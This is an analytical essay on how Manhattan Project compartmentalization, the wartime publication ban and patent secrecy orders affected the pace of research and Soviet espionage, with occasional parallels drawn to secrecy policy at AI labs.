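Much of Szilard's memorandum concerns bad decisions rather than missing information. He blamed four months of delay on the choice of an unsuitable engineering firm, Stone and Webster, and five on moving an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee. Together, those nine months exceed any delay he attributed to a compartment. He thought the bad decisions and the compartments were connected, because the rules kept scientists from different projects apart and they could not form a common opinion. But he also wrote that the Chicago scientists were almost unanimously against Stone and Webster and said so freely in the laboratory. They had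 the information and had discussed it, but the people in charge did not ask them.

Szilard was not a neutral witness. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* recounts that Groves drafted a letter in October 1942 proposing to intern him as an enemy alien, and kept him under surveillance throughout the war. Szilard's memorandum is valuable because he wrote it during the project and included dates and names, but he wrote it to win an argument. His technical judgement was also pessimistic. He gave the Hanford reactors and one of the two main uranium plants roughly even chances of working, and both worked.

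### Abelson's thermal diffusion

Thermal diffusion, Philip Abelson's method of separating uranium isotopes, is probably the most famous idea that reached Los Alamos late. Abelson worked for the Navy, which Roosevelt had kept out of the bomb project. His method put a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter uranium-235 tended to collect near the hot surface and rise. The process enriched the uranium only slightly and used enormous amounts of steam.

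Oppenheimer learned of Abelson's progress in the spring of 1944. Abelson later said that he had passed the news, in the balcony of a Washington theatre, to a Navy man bound for Los Alamos. Oppenheimer saw that the method's slightly enriched product could feed the other separation plants at Oak Ridge, which would then produce bomb material faster. He told Groves in April, and in June Groves ordered a plant, S-50, with a deadline of 90 days. It began operating partially in September, but leaks kept it from full output until 1945.

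S-50 is thought to have brought the uranium bomb forward by about a week, and it would have helped more if it had been built earlier. Groves wrote in his memoir that he would have started much sooner and built a bigger plant if he had recognized the method's potential, and that this would have had an appreciable effect on production in June and July 1945.

Compartments were less clearly to blame. Bush and Conant had received reports on Abelson's work in 1942, and Groves had visited his laboratory that year. All three had access across compartments, and they passed over the method because they judged it as a complete way of making bomb material, and it was too slow for that. Oppenheimer had a different problem in mind and found a use for it.

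This supports Szilard's claim from a few weeks earlier that nobody can tell in advance who will have the idea that makes older methods obsolete. He wanted large groups of scientists to have all the basic facts for that reason. Need-to-know relied on Groves and a few others to notice every useful connection, and in this case they missed one for more than a year.

### Feynman's two stories

Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young theoretical physicist, told two stories about compartments in his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*. In one, enlisted men, mostly recent high-school graduates with a talent for engineering, ran IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy different bomb designs would release, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got permission from the security staff, and Feynman gave the men a lecture on the purpose of the work. They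 became excited, began working at night without supervision and invented better procedures.

By Feynman's count, the group solved three problems in the nine months before the lecture and nine in the three months after it, which is nine times the rate. He said all he'd had to do was tell them what they were working on.

Feynman's own account contains other explanations for the ninefold gain. He had just taken over the group from a physicist who, he said, had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he neglected to supervise it. The men also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, using cards of different colours. This method would have raised output whatever they knew about the bomb, although they might not have bothered to invent it if the numbers had still meant nothing to them. The story is good evidence that ignorance of a project's purpose can sap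 motivation, but it rests on one man's memory after 30 years, and we can't determine from it how much of the gain came from the lecture.

Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving large containers of uranium dissolved in water. They planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. The Army had told the plant's managers roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and they assumed they were safe because they would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount start a chain reaction.

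Los Alamos calculated safe limits and sent Feynman to inspect the plant. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he warned that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for safety unless the plant's staff knew how the uranium behaved. He then explained the physics of neutrons to them, and the engineers changed how they stored and handled the uranium.

Nobody inside the compartment could have caught this error. It probably caused little delay, because Segrè noticed it before the plant held dangerous quantities, but an accident could have killed workers and shut down part of a plant the uranium bomb depended on. The managers needed to know about slow neutrons, so they would have been told if Groves's rule had been applied perfectly. But the people who understood the danger didn't know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium, and the people at Oak Ridge didn't know there was anything to ask.

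### Groves's defence

Groves thought scientists left to themselves would lose focus. In an interview with Groueff, he described his first visit to the Chicago laboratory, where he found four or five competing proposals for cooling a reactor. He complained that the scientists were "scattering their shots in all directions". After about an hour with Szilard and Compton, he had ruled out all but two and more or less settled on one, which used helium. He argued that development engineers always want to improve a design, and that somebody has to make them stop once it is good enough.

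Helium turned out to be the wrong choice. DuPont examined it closely and went back to water, as Groves acknowledged. Szilard's memorandum shows that the water design was nearly unavailable when DuPont needed it. Eugene Wigner, the physicist behind the design, had only one engineer for much of 1942, and in November DuPont's engineers ranked it last of four systems. In September, a directive had told the Chicago scientists to drop any cooling system that could not produce useful quantities of plutonium by spring 1944. Szilard wrote that if they had obeyed it, DuPont would have had no water design to adopt.

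This episode is evidence against narrowing research too early, which is a separate policy from hiding information. The Chicago scientists knew about all the cooling systems. Groves treated focus and compartments as parts of the same discipline, but a manager can tell people what to work on and still let them learn what others are doing. Oppenheimer's laboratory worked roughly this way.

Groves's account of the detonators better supports dividing up the work. The plutonium bomb used ordinary explosives to compress the metal, and their detonators were unreliable. Groves asked DuPont's regular explosives department to improve them. By his recollection, it delivered a better version around July 1, 1945, which lowered the risk of the detonators causing a failure from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000. A manager can specify what a detonator has to do, and explosives engineers can meet the specification without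 knowing how to design the bomb. The same approach would not have produced Oppenheimer's use for thermal diffusion, because nobody could have specified it before he thought of it.

Stanley Goldberg, in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), thought that histories of the project had emphasized the scientists' brilliance, especially at Los Alamos. He stressed that Groves saw their work as crucial but as only one of many things the project needed to succeed. Groves also had to get factories built, raw materials delivered and production schedules met. Physicists saw the delays in physics, so their complaints can make those delays seem the most important.

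Wellerstein argues in his history that secrecy also shielded the project from people who might have interfered with it, including members of Congress. Avoiding hearings and budget fights may save a project a lot of time. But that benefit came from keeping outsiders ignorant, so it does not justify keeping Urey's group from talking to Szilard's.

### Why no one can total the delay

The individual delays cannot simply be added together. Smyth recounts that in May 1942 Conant counted five ways of producing bomb material that seemed about equally likely to succeed. The project pursued several at once, so a month lost on one delayed the first bomb only if progress on the others did not make up for it. Losses could also overlap. If the plutonium chemists had lost six months while DuPont was still building the reactors, they might still have finished by the time the plutonium arrived.

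The effect of compartments is also hard to separate from the effects of the project's other problems. Between 1939 and 1942 the project was short of money, changed its organization several times and treated its foreign-born physicists with suspicion. Szilard blamed all of these, as well as compartments, for lost time.

Secrecy caused some of the gaps in the written record. Smyth warns that documents from around the end of 1941 often left out the importance of plutonium, and even the bomb itself, for security reasons. Such documents can conceal who knew an idea and when, which a historian has to establish to determine whether a barrier delayed it.

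Szilard thought the largest loss was the methods that people might have invented if they had known the facts. He wrote that this loss "cannot be objectively evaluated", and expected a rapid succession of inventions once the barriers were removed. The time Groves believed he had saved is equally hard to measure, because nobody can count the weeks that physicists would have spent on one another's problems without compartments.

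## What wartime atomic secrecy protected and what leaked

The Manhattan Project's barriers would have been worth a long delay if they had kept a rival from building the bomb. The main rivals were Germany and the Soviet Union. Germany never came close, and American secrecy was probably a minor reason for that. The Soviet Union learned of British plans for a bomb in 1941, had a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb by October 1945, and tested its own bomb in August 1949. By most estimates, its spies saved it one to three years.

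### How physicists stopped publishing

Physicists began the secrecy years before Groves took charge. In 1935, Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. He tried again in early 1939, after the discovery that uranium nuclei can split. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt from letters and interviews.

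The sensitive question was how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, because these neutrons can split more nuclei and keep a chain reaction going. Fermi first answered Szilard's request for secrecy with "Nuts!" but later agreed to accept a majority decision. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would submit papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

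Several American groups and leading British physicists supported the plan, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and they needed publications to raise money. An inaccurate American news release had also led them to believe that the main result was already out. On April 22, 1939, Nature published their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons.

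Weart credits that paper with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. In Germany, two sets of scientists independently wrote to the government about it. This is good evidence that publishing an idea can prompt a rival to pursue it. But the British programme concluded that a small bomb was possible, and that conclusion reached Washington in 1941, so the publication also helped the United States, which eventually won the race.

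Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a thesis on uranium. In late May, Louis Turner at Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner agreed to delay publication. But on June 15 the Physical Review printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson that described the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not seen its connection to fission.

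After scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication of fission research, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Although it had no government staff, within a few weeks it controlled what Americans published on fission. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date, but some waited a long time. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement asking for the release of research withheld during the war.

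Breit's committee provided outer security, which kept papers from foreign readers but let at least some American specialists keep reading one another's work. The rule that separated Urey's group from Fermi's at Columbia came later, in the autumn of 1940. If the publication ban worked, that would therefore support AI labs' decision to stop publishing their main advances, but it would provide little evidence about whether they should also separate their own researchers from one another.

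### Fermi's graphite and Bothe's error

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* uses one withheld result as its main historical example of secrecy changing a race. The result concerned moderators, materials that slow neutrons in a reactor without capturing too many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In 1940, Fermi and Anderson found that carbon captures very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request.

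In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured neutron capture in carbon in Heidelberg and found much more than Fermi had. They concluded that carbon would hardly work as a moderator unless the uranium was enriched. Aschenbrenner argues that the Germans could have corrected this error if they had seen Fermi's figure. Instead they pursued heavy water, which he calls "a decisive wrong path that ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort". Weart had argued more cautiously that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

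In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth tested this story against the German reports and a modern computer simulation. The figures below are capture cross sections, which measure how readily a material absorbs slow neutrons. They are in millibarns, and lower is better for a reactor.

| Source of the figure | What it describes | Capture (millibarns) |
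|---|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg, 1939 | Pure carbon, from theory | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 | Pure carbon | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | Pure carbon | 7.5 |
| Chicago laboratory, 1942 | Pure carbon | 4.9 |
| Park and colleagues | Pure carbon, modern simulation | 3.15 |
| Park and colleagues | Bothe's graphite, corrected | 7.7 |
| Karl-Heinz Höcker, 1940 | Highest value at which a reactor could work | 7.8 |

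Bothe and Jensen put a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite bricks and measured how far the neutrons spread. To find out how much of the neutron capture came from impurities, they burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the ash. The ash absorbed little, so they attributed most of the capture to carbon itself. But the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and much of it had escaped as gas during the burning. They also used too low a figure for how often carbon scatters neutrons, which raised their result for the graphite by about a fifth.

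The Germans found the boron without Fermi's help, and by early 1942 they had most of the correction that Aschenbrenner thinks they lacked. In April 1941, Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported that boron might explain Bothe's result and that some of it could have escaped in the burning. The Army Ordnance Office, which ran the German programme, knew about the boron when it reviewed the work in February 1942. Its officials wrote that carbon probably captured fewer neutrons than Bothe's figure implied, but they rejected graphite because they thought it was practically impossible to make carbon any purer.

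The Germans also had a real problem with materials. Even with the errors removed, Bothe's graphite had a neutron-capture cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, almost exactly Höcker's limit. Park and colleagues attribute the American success mainly to an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, which the project's physicists learned of in the winter of 1941–42. Manufacturers then heated their graphite to about 3,000°C to drive out other impurities, and the project could give their orders the highest wartime priority. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry needed the coke the country made from coal.

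Fermi's figure could still have made a difference if the Germans had seen it in 1940, before Bothe's experiment. Because it agreed with Heisenberg's prediction, Bothe might have blamed his result on impurities in his graphite rather than on carbon itself. The army might then have put more effort into purifying graphite. American manufacturers also resisted that work at first. One told Szilard that boron-free graphite would take more research than it wanted to do, and it helped solve the problem only after the government took over its production capacity. Park and colleagues make a good case that Germany could not have produced enough pure graphite in 1942, but they cannot rule out that an earlier, more determined effort would have succeeded.

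The evidence therefore supports only a weak form of Aschenbrenner's claim. Secrecy denied Bothe a useful check, which may have helped turn the German programme away from graphite, but there is no good evidence that secrecy doomed the programme. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's history in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of the German failure. Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at its start. Even with a working graphite reactor, Germany would still have had most of the work of building a bomb to do.

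Compartmentalization may also have hurt German research in this episode. The Army Ordnance Office distributed reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe, the scientist best placed to correct the carbon measurement, apparently never learned directly of Hanle's boron measurements. Park and colleagues calculate that if he had known of them and used the better scattering figure he adopted in 1944, he could have reached 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon, almost the value the Manhattan Project used. They don't say that the distribution rule caused this gap in his knowledge, and the army rejected graphite despite knowing about Hanle's work.

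Withholding Fermi's result on carbon also hindered the Allies. French physicists who had escaped to Britain were committed to heavy water, and they led the British to see carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart points out that the result could have redirected their work as well as the Germans'.

### The missing papers

The publication ban kept results secret, but outsiders could still see that physicists had stopped publishing. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the war, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. He inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research.

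Flerov had a personal reason to notice, because no American had responded when he and Konstantin Petrzhak published their discovery in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin later recalled that this silence helped convince the Soviets that America was developing a bomb, as quoted by Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science.

Flerov's letter probably did not start the Soviet programme by itself. A review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books says it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet officials also had better information from a spy in London, who had reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's 1995 summary of Holloway's research. Scientific Russia's profile of Flerov says the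 army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that Western countries were working on the bomb.

Flerov could infer from the silence that a project existed, but not which methods worked. A spy could have learned more, but noticing the silence was free and carried no risk. Breit's committee made the silence slightly less noticeable by releasing harmless papers. To hide the project completely, it would have needed prominent physicists to keep publishing plausible work on nuclear physics, which would have taken some of their time. Earlier openness also made the silence easier to interpret. The Carnegie Corporation notes that Soviet researchers had learned of American and German progress from a New York Times article in 1940.

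### What each spy could see

Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the Manhattan Project. Historians still dispute some details of what these sources passed on, but the jobs of four of them allow a rough comparison between the open laboratory at Los Alamos and the compartmentalized production sites.

| Spy | Job | Main information passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, from the British team | The design of the plutonium bomb, production rates and ideas for improved bombs |
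| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | The principle of the plutonium bomb and results from experiments on it |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Rough sketches of parts for the explosives and a partial description of the bomb |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety technician at Oak Ridge and in Dayton, Ohio | Production of bomb materials, including polonium |

Holloway credits Fuchs with giving the Soviets key information about implosion, the plutonium bomb's method of compressing the metal with explosives. Koval knew how the project made and handled polonium, which was part of the small neutron source that started the chain reaction at the right moment. But in his job he saw much less than Fuchs did of how the whole bomb fitted together.

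The cases of Hall and Greenglass seem at first to support Groves's fear that open discussion at Los Alamos would make every spy there more valuable. Hall arrived as a teenager with no seniority, yet he could describe the most important new idea in the programme. Greenglass also worked at Los Alamos, but as an enlisted technician he could not discuss the work as freely as the scientists could, and he passed on much less.

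The comparison is weaker than it looks. Hall worked on implosion experiments and Fuchs calculated how the implosion would behave, so both needed to know about the method under any secrecy rule. Greenglass had less scientific training and might not have been able to report much more even if he had been given a full explanation. Koval's job took him through many parts of the production sites because radiation had to be checked wherever there was radioactive material. A need-to-know rule can give a fairly junior employee broad access if the job spans several compartments.

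Fuchs's own career is a better comparison, because his ability and training were the same throughout. Before he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, he worked in New York on one method of separating uranium and gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about it. He said in his later confession that he understood the scale of the American programme and the importance of plutonium only after reaching Los Alamos. The barriers around his New York work limited what he could betray, but they don't account for the whole difference, because his assignment there was also different.

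Some information also got past the barriers Groves kept at Los Alamos. He had excluded production schedules from the weekly colloquium, but in September 1945 Fuchs told his courier, Harry Gold, how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Fuchs also described advanced ideas for better bombs. A month later, Soviet intelligence sent Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet project, a detailed plan of the implosion bomb.

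The value of each spy also depended on what the Soviets lacked. In 1945 they had no plutonium, so even a perfect bomb design could not be their most urgent need. Information on reactors or uranium processing might have saved them more time. We cannot separate these effects using four spies with different jobs, but the cases do suggest that compartments are best at protecting work outside a spy's own assignment, since they could not have kept implosion secret from someone assigned to work on it.

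### How much time the Soviets saved

In 1951, the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy concluded that Fuchs, Greenglass and two other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. It did so soon after the Soviet test had surprised American officials, and without access to Soviet records. Holloway, who had far better evidence, judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that the intelligence saved roughly one and a half to three years.

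The Soviets' own work gives some support to the lower end of that range. Their first bomb copied the American design because its builders wanted the version most certain to work. Soviet scientists were also developing a lighter, more powerful design, which they tested in 1951. Building the copy may have delayed that design, although they also learned from the work.

Spying was only one reason the Soviet Union built a bomb so quickly. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* explains that Stalin made the project a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima, and that hundreds of thousands of people, including builders, worked on it in the late 1940s. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* credits outstanding pre-war physics and the state's ability to concentrate resources, as well as very valuable intelligence. By the Soviets' own account, they saved at least a year by seizing uranium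 around the end of the war in Europe, which compartmentalization in American laboratories could not have prevented.

The Soviets also limited their own gains from espionage. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could show the stolen material to only a few colleagues, and the material had to be checked because it might have been wrong or planted. Many Soviet scientists therefore repeated experiments whose results Kurchatov already had. An AI lab that stole a training method could probably check it faster by running a small test on its own computers.

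If Holloway is right, spying cut the American lead from about six or seven years to four. That is a large loss, similar in size to the delay of at least 18 months that Szilard blamed on secrecy inside the American programme. But the two figures do not describe a single choice, because the barrier Szilard blamed most dated from 1940 and did nothing to stop Fuchs, who arrived in America in late 1943.

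A fairer comparison would use the delay that tighter compartments inside Los Alamos would have caused, which nobody has measured. If they had slowed the laboratory by 10%, the time from its opening to the first test would have grown from about 27 months to about 30, and the bomb would have come three months later, provided its material was ready on time. If they had also prevented a third of an 18-month Soviet gain, they would have delayed the Soviet bomb by six months. The 10% and the one-third are invented, but the example shows that modest barriers could have delayed the Soviet bomb more than the American one.

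The project's leaders could not have made that trade so calmly in 1943. They believed they were racing Germany, and a three-month delay might have lost them that race or prolonged the war with Japan. The delay would have mattered less to the American lead over the Soviet Union, because Stalin began his crash programme in response to Hiroshima and might have started three months later if the bombing had happened three months later.

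Hiroshima also revealed that the bomb worked, a fact that compartments could not protect. Within a week, the US government published Smyth's official account, which described the main methods that had succeeded in producing bomb material. Soviet scientists read it in translation. It left out the design of the plutonium bomb, but Fuchs had already given that to the Soviet Union.

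## Patent secrecy orders and the inventions that did not follow

Economists have since used patents to come close to measuring how many inventions wartime secrecy prevented, which Szilard doubted anyone could do. Later patents cite an earlier one if they cover closely related work, so the number of citations gives a rough count of the inventions that followed. Economists can then compare these counts for inventions that a government kept secret and for similar ones it allowed to be published.

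These studies mostly find that secrecy reduces follow-on innovation. In one, work related to a secret invention led to about 40% fewer later patents while the secrecy lasted. The losses varied, and some groups of inventors showed no detectable loss.

### How a secrecy order worked

On July 1, 1940, Congress let the Patent Office keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. The economist Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used agency records to reconstruct how the programme worked. An examiner who thought an application related to national defence sent it to a special office, where staff from four agencies, including Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), could review it. If any agency asked for secrecy, the Patent Office stopped examining the application and sent the applicant a standard letter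 that forbade disclosing the invention without permission and included no way to appeal. From 1941, anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Any one agency could impose a secrecy order, but the patent office would lift it early only if all four agencies agreed, which took two to six months. One official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. Compartments in an AI lab could accumulate the same way if one security officer could close off a project but only a committee could reopen it.

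An applicant under a secrecy order could ask permission to tell particular people about the invention if development or manufacture required it, but had to vouch for their reliability. Firms doing research under OSRD contracts could use this process to inform military suppliers. The arrangement resembled need-to-know access, with the government deciding who qualified.

By mid-June 1945 the patent office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, about one for every 25 applications. From 1942 to 1944, it kept between a quarter and a third of applications secret in the broad category that included radar. It also issued many orders for synthetic rubber and fuel refining, which had large civilian markets. On November 30, 1945, the government cancelled nearly all the orders. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions. Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of his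 analysis because the mass cancellation did not apply to them.

### Long secrecy against short secrecy

Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so the secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore make secrecy look helpful.

Gross got around this by using the sudden end of the programme, which meant that an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months. He compared the secret patents from each year with ordinary patents from the same field and year, then checked whether the earlier secret patents did worse relative to their peers than the later ones. He also ran the test on applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret and found no such pattern, so being singled out for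 review does not explain the results.

Across all firms, he found no detectable effect of longer secrecy on whether a patent was ever cited. An effect appeared only when he separated firms with OSRD contracts from everyone else. Among non-contractors' patents, a secret patent filed in 1945 was about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once than one filed in 1940, after adjusting for the difference between ordinary patents from those years. About 86% of all patents in this group were cited at least once. He detected no effect among contractors' patents.

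Gross had a good reason to split the sample, because contractors could get permission to share their inventions. That makes coincidence a less likely explanation for an effect that appears only after the split. He also found the effect in citations from other organizations' patents but not in an organization's citations of its own earlier work, as we would expect if the orders kept outsiders from learning about the inventions while the inventor's colleagues kept building on them.

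If permission to share protected the contractors, need-to-know rules may slow research much less than total silence does, provided officials grant permission readily. But the contractors also had a government customer, which gave them a reason to keep developing their work. Gross's data cannot separate the effects of these two advantages.

Patents filed three or four years after a secret one were less likely to cite it if it had stayed secret for longer, but the difference faded among later patents. Gross interprets this as the loss of a generation of follow-on inventions rather than a permanent loss of the ideas. In a race that may last only a few years, losing the first generation could be almost as bad as losing them all.

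Patents began listing citations only in February 1947, so the citation count misses anything patented during the war, the period that matters most. To cover those years, Gross also tracked new technical words from one patent title to later ones. Words from inventions that were kept secret for a long time spread less, which supports the main result, but fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new words came from secret patents.

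### Firms that changed field

Secrecy orders also affected which fields firms worked in after the war. Gross measured the share of each firm's wartime applications in a field that the office had made secret, then checked whether the firm still patented in that field. The table gives his estimates, in percentage points, of how much less likely a firm was to keep patenting in a field if all its applications there had been made secret than if almost none had.

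| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 27 | 30 | 25 |
| Firms without OSRD contracts | 40 | 38 | 26 |
| Firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents | 67 | 65 | 40 |
| Firms with OSRD contracts | No detectable fall | No detectable fall | No detectable fall |

Some firms stopped patenting altogether for a time. Gross could not be certain whether they had stopped inventing or had started keeping their inventions as trade secrets. He thought they had probably changed their research, because small firms reacted most, while large firms would be more likely to switch to trade secrets.

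The orders also kept inventions off the market. Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the country's largest chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. The catalogues contained about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed, but the 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained almost none of the terms from secret patents. By 1949 there was no significant difference. The search covered only one company, and others may have sold products that did the same job.

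These losses may not have slowed American invention much overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war. But Gross had no comparable group of fields to show how fast they would have grown without the orders.

### Whether the secrets held

Gross tested whether the programme kept inventions secret by looking for words from secret patents in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Before 1945, use of these words had not risen from its pre-war level any more than use of words from ordinary patents. Their use jumped in 1945, as the orders ended, and stayed higher for at least a decade. Gross concluded that the programme seemed to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

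This is good evidence that the secrets did not leak into print, but rivals also learn in other ways. Gross's test would not detect a spy who passed on radar secrets, as Fuchs did with atomic ones. So we know something about how the orders harmed American inventors, but very little about how much they slowed Germany or Japan.

### Secrecy orders since 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the programme permanent. An order now lasts a year, the government can renew it as often as it likes, and inventors can appeal. Orders have become rare. Between 2005 and 2015 there were 1,171 orders and 5.8 million applications, or about one order per 5,000 applications. A 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, lists the Act among the precedents for legal limits on research.

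De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2023), in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, used the Invention Secrecy Act to study what happens while an invention is still secret. They looked at the older patents that the secret ones had built on, because people cannot cite a patent they are not allowed to see.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues tested whether publishing a patent draws more inventors into its line of work. They compared 505 older patents, each cited by a later patent that stayed secret for more than three years, with 1,244 matched controls whose successors were published normally. For example, if a secret antenna patent from 1988 cited one from 1982, a control would be another 1982 antenna patent with exactly as many citations by 1988. If publication draws inventors in, the control should receive more citations after 1988 than the patent with the secret successor.

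Patents with secret successors received about 1.35 fewer citations while the order was in force, against an average of 3.31, a reduction of 41%. The reduction was 45% when the count ran until five years after the government released the secret patent, so inventors did not make up the lost work in that time. A statistical model better suited to small counts put the two reductions at 29% and 33%, which makes the direction of the result more certain than its size.

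The matching might have missed some difference between secret inventions and ordinary ones. De Rassenfosse and colleagues checked this with orders that lasted less than a year. These should have had no effect, because the Patent Office then published applications only when it granted them, usually after about two years, and the researchers found no effect. They also considered whether defence firms were still inventing but had stopped filing patents. But the reduction was, if anything, larger in citations from organizations that did no research for the Pentagon, and it also appeared in fields where the government had never issued an order.

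The 41% applies only to the work around one hidden invention. An engineer who never heard of the secret antenna presumably worked on something else, which may have been nearly as useful. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much secrecy slows research across a whole country or lab.

### Publishing sooner

If hiding inventions reduces later work, publishing them sooner should increase it. An American law passed in 1999 made it possible to test this. Before the change, the Patent Office kept every application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The law required it to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

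*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compares 316,563 American patent applications from 1998 to 2003 with their European twins, applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. Europe had always published applications after 18 months, so the law changed only the American half of each pair. After it took effect, the American patents gained 14.7% more citations over ten years, relative to their twins, and their first few citations came 25% to 29% sooner. The estimate is probably too low, because anyone who read European patents could already have learned of these inventions early.

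Firms' citations of their own patents did not rise significantly. Their staff could learn about colleagues' inventions without waiting for the Patent Office to publish them. Secrecy toward outsiders thus seems to have delayed them without noticeably delaying insiders, as outer security is meant to do.

Hegde and colleagues also found signs that inventors duplicated less work. Very similar patents became less common, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Patents that were related but less similar overlapped more, which suggests that inventors were drawing on a wider range of work.

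The effect on research spending is disputed. In the published version of the study, Hegde and colleagues report that listed firms with more exposure to the change raised their research and development spending by 4%. *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* (Valentine, 2019) concludes that the same law weakened the incentive to innovate and led firms to spend less. A firm that publishes earlier helps its competitors, so either result is plausible. The dispute matters less inside a single lab, where the same company benefits whichever team uses an idea.

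### Scientists cut off by war

The First World War caused a larger break in the flow of ideas. Journals crossed the front lines late or not at all, organizers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted those of Germany and its partners. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the effects using papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Citations of the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably failed to cite the new work because they had not heard of it, not out of patriotism.

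Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had depended on the enemy's best research, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had depended on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had lost access to leading foreign work also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations and fewer new concepts that later appeared in patents.

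The war disrupted science in many other ways, but both groups in this comparison lived in the same country. The results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, whom governments had recruited to work on weapons. They also checked obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at unusual rates.

After losing access to research, scientists who had relied on the top 1% of it lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. A lab that protects only its most important ideas would restrict fewer people and conversations, but it would hide the results likely to be most useful to everyone else.

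### Engineered mice and a programming contest

Published ideas can still be hard to use. In the 1990s, American biologists could read about certain genetically engineered mice, but patents limited how they could use them. According to the American Economic Association, the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, signed agreements with DuPont in 1998 and 1999 that removed this barrier for academics.

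*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on these mice with research on mice that the agreements did not cover, before and after the change. Easier access brought in new researchers and led them to explore a wider range of topics. It did not reduce the creation of new mice, as it might have if weaker property rights had discouraged inventors. The study concerns permission to use a tool rather than secrecy, so it is mainly evidence of what is lost by restricting who may work with something.

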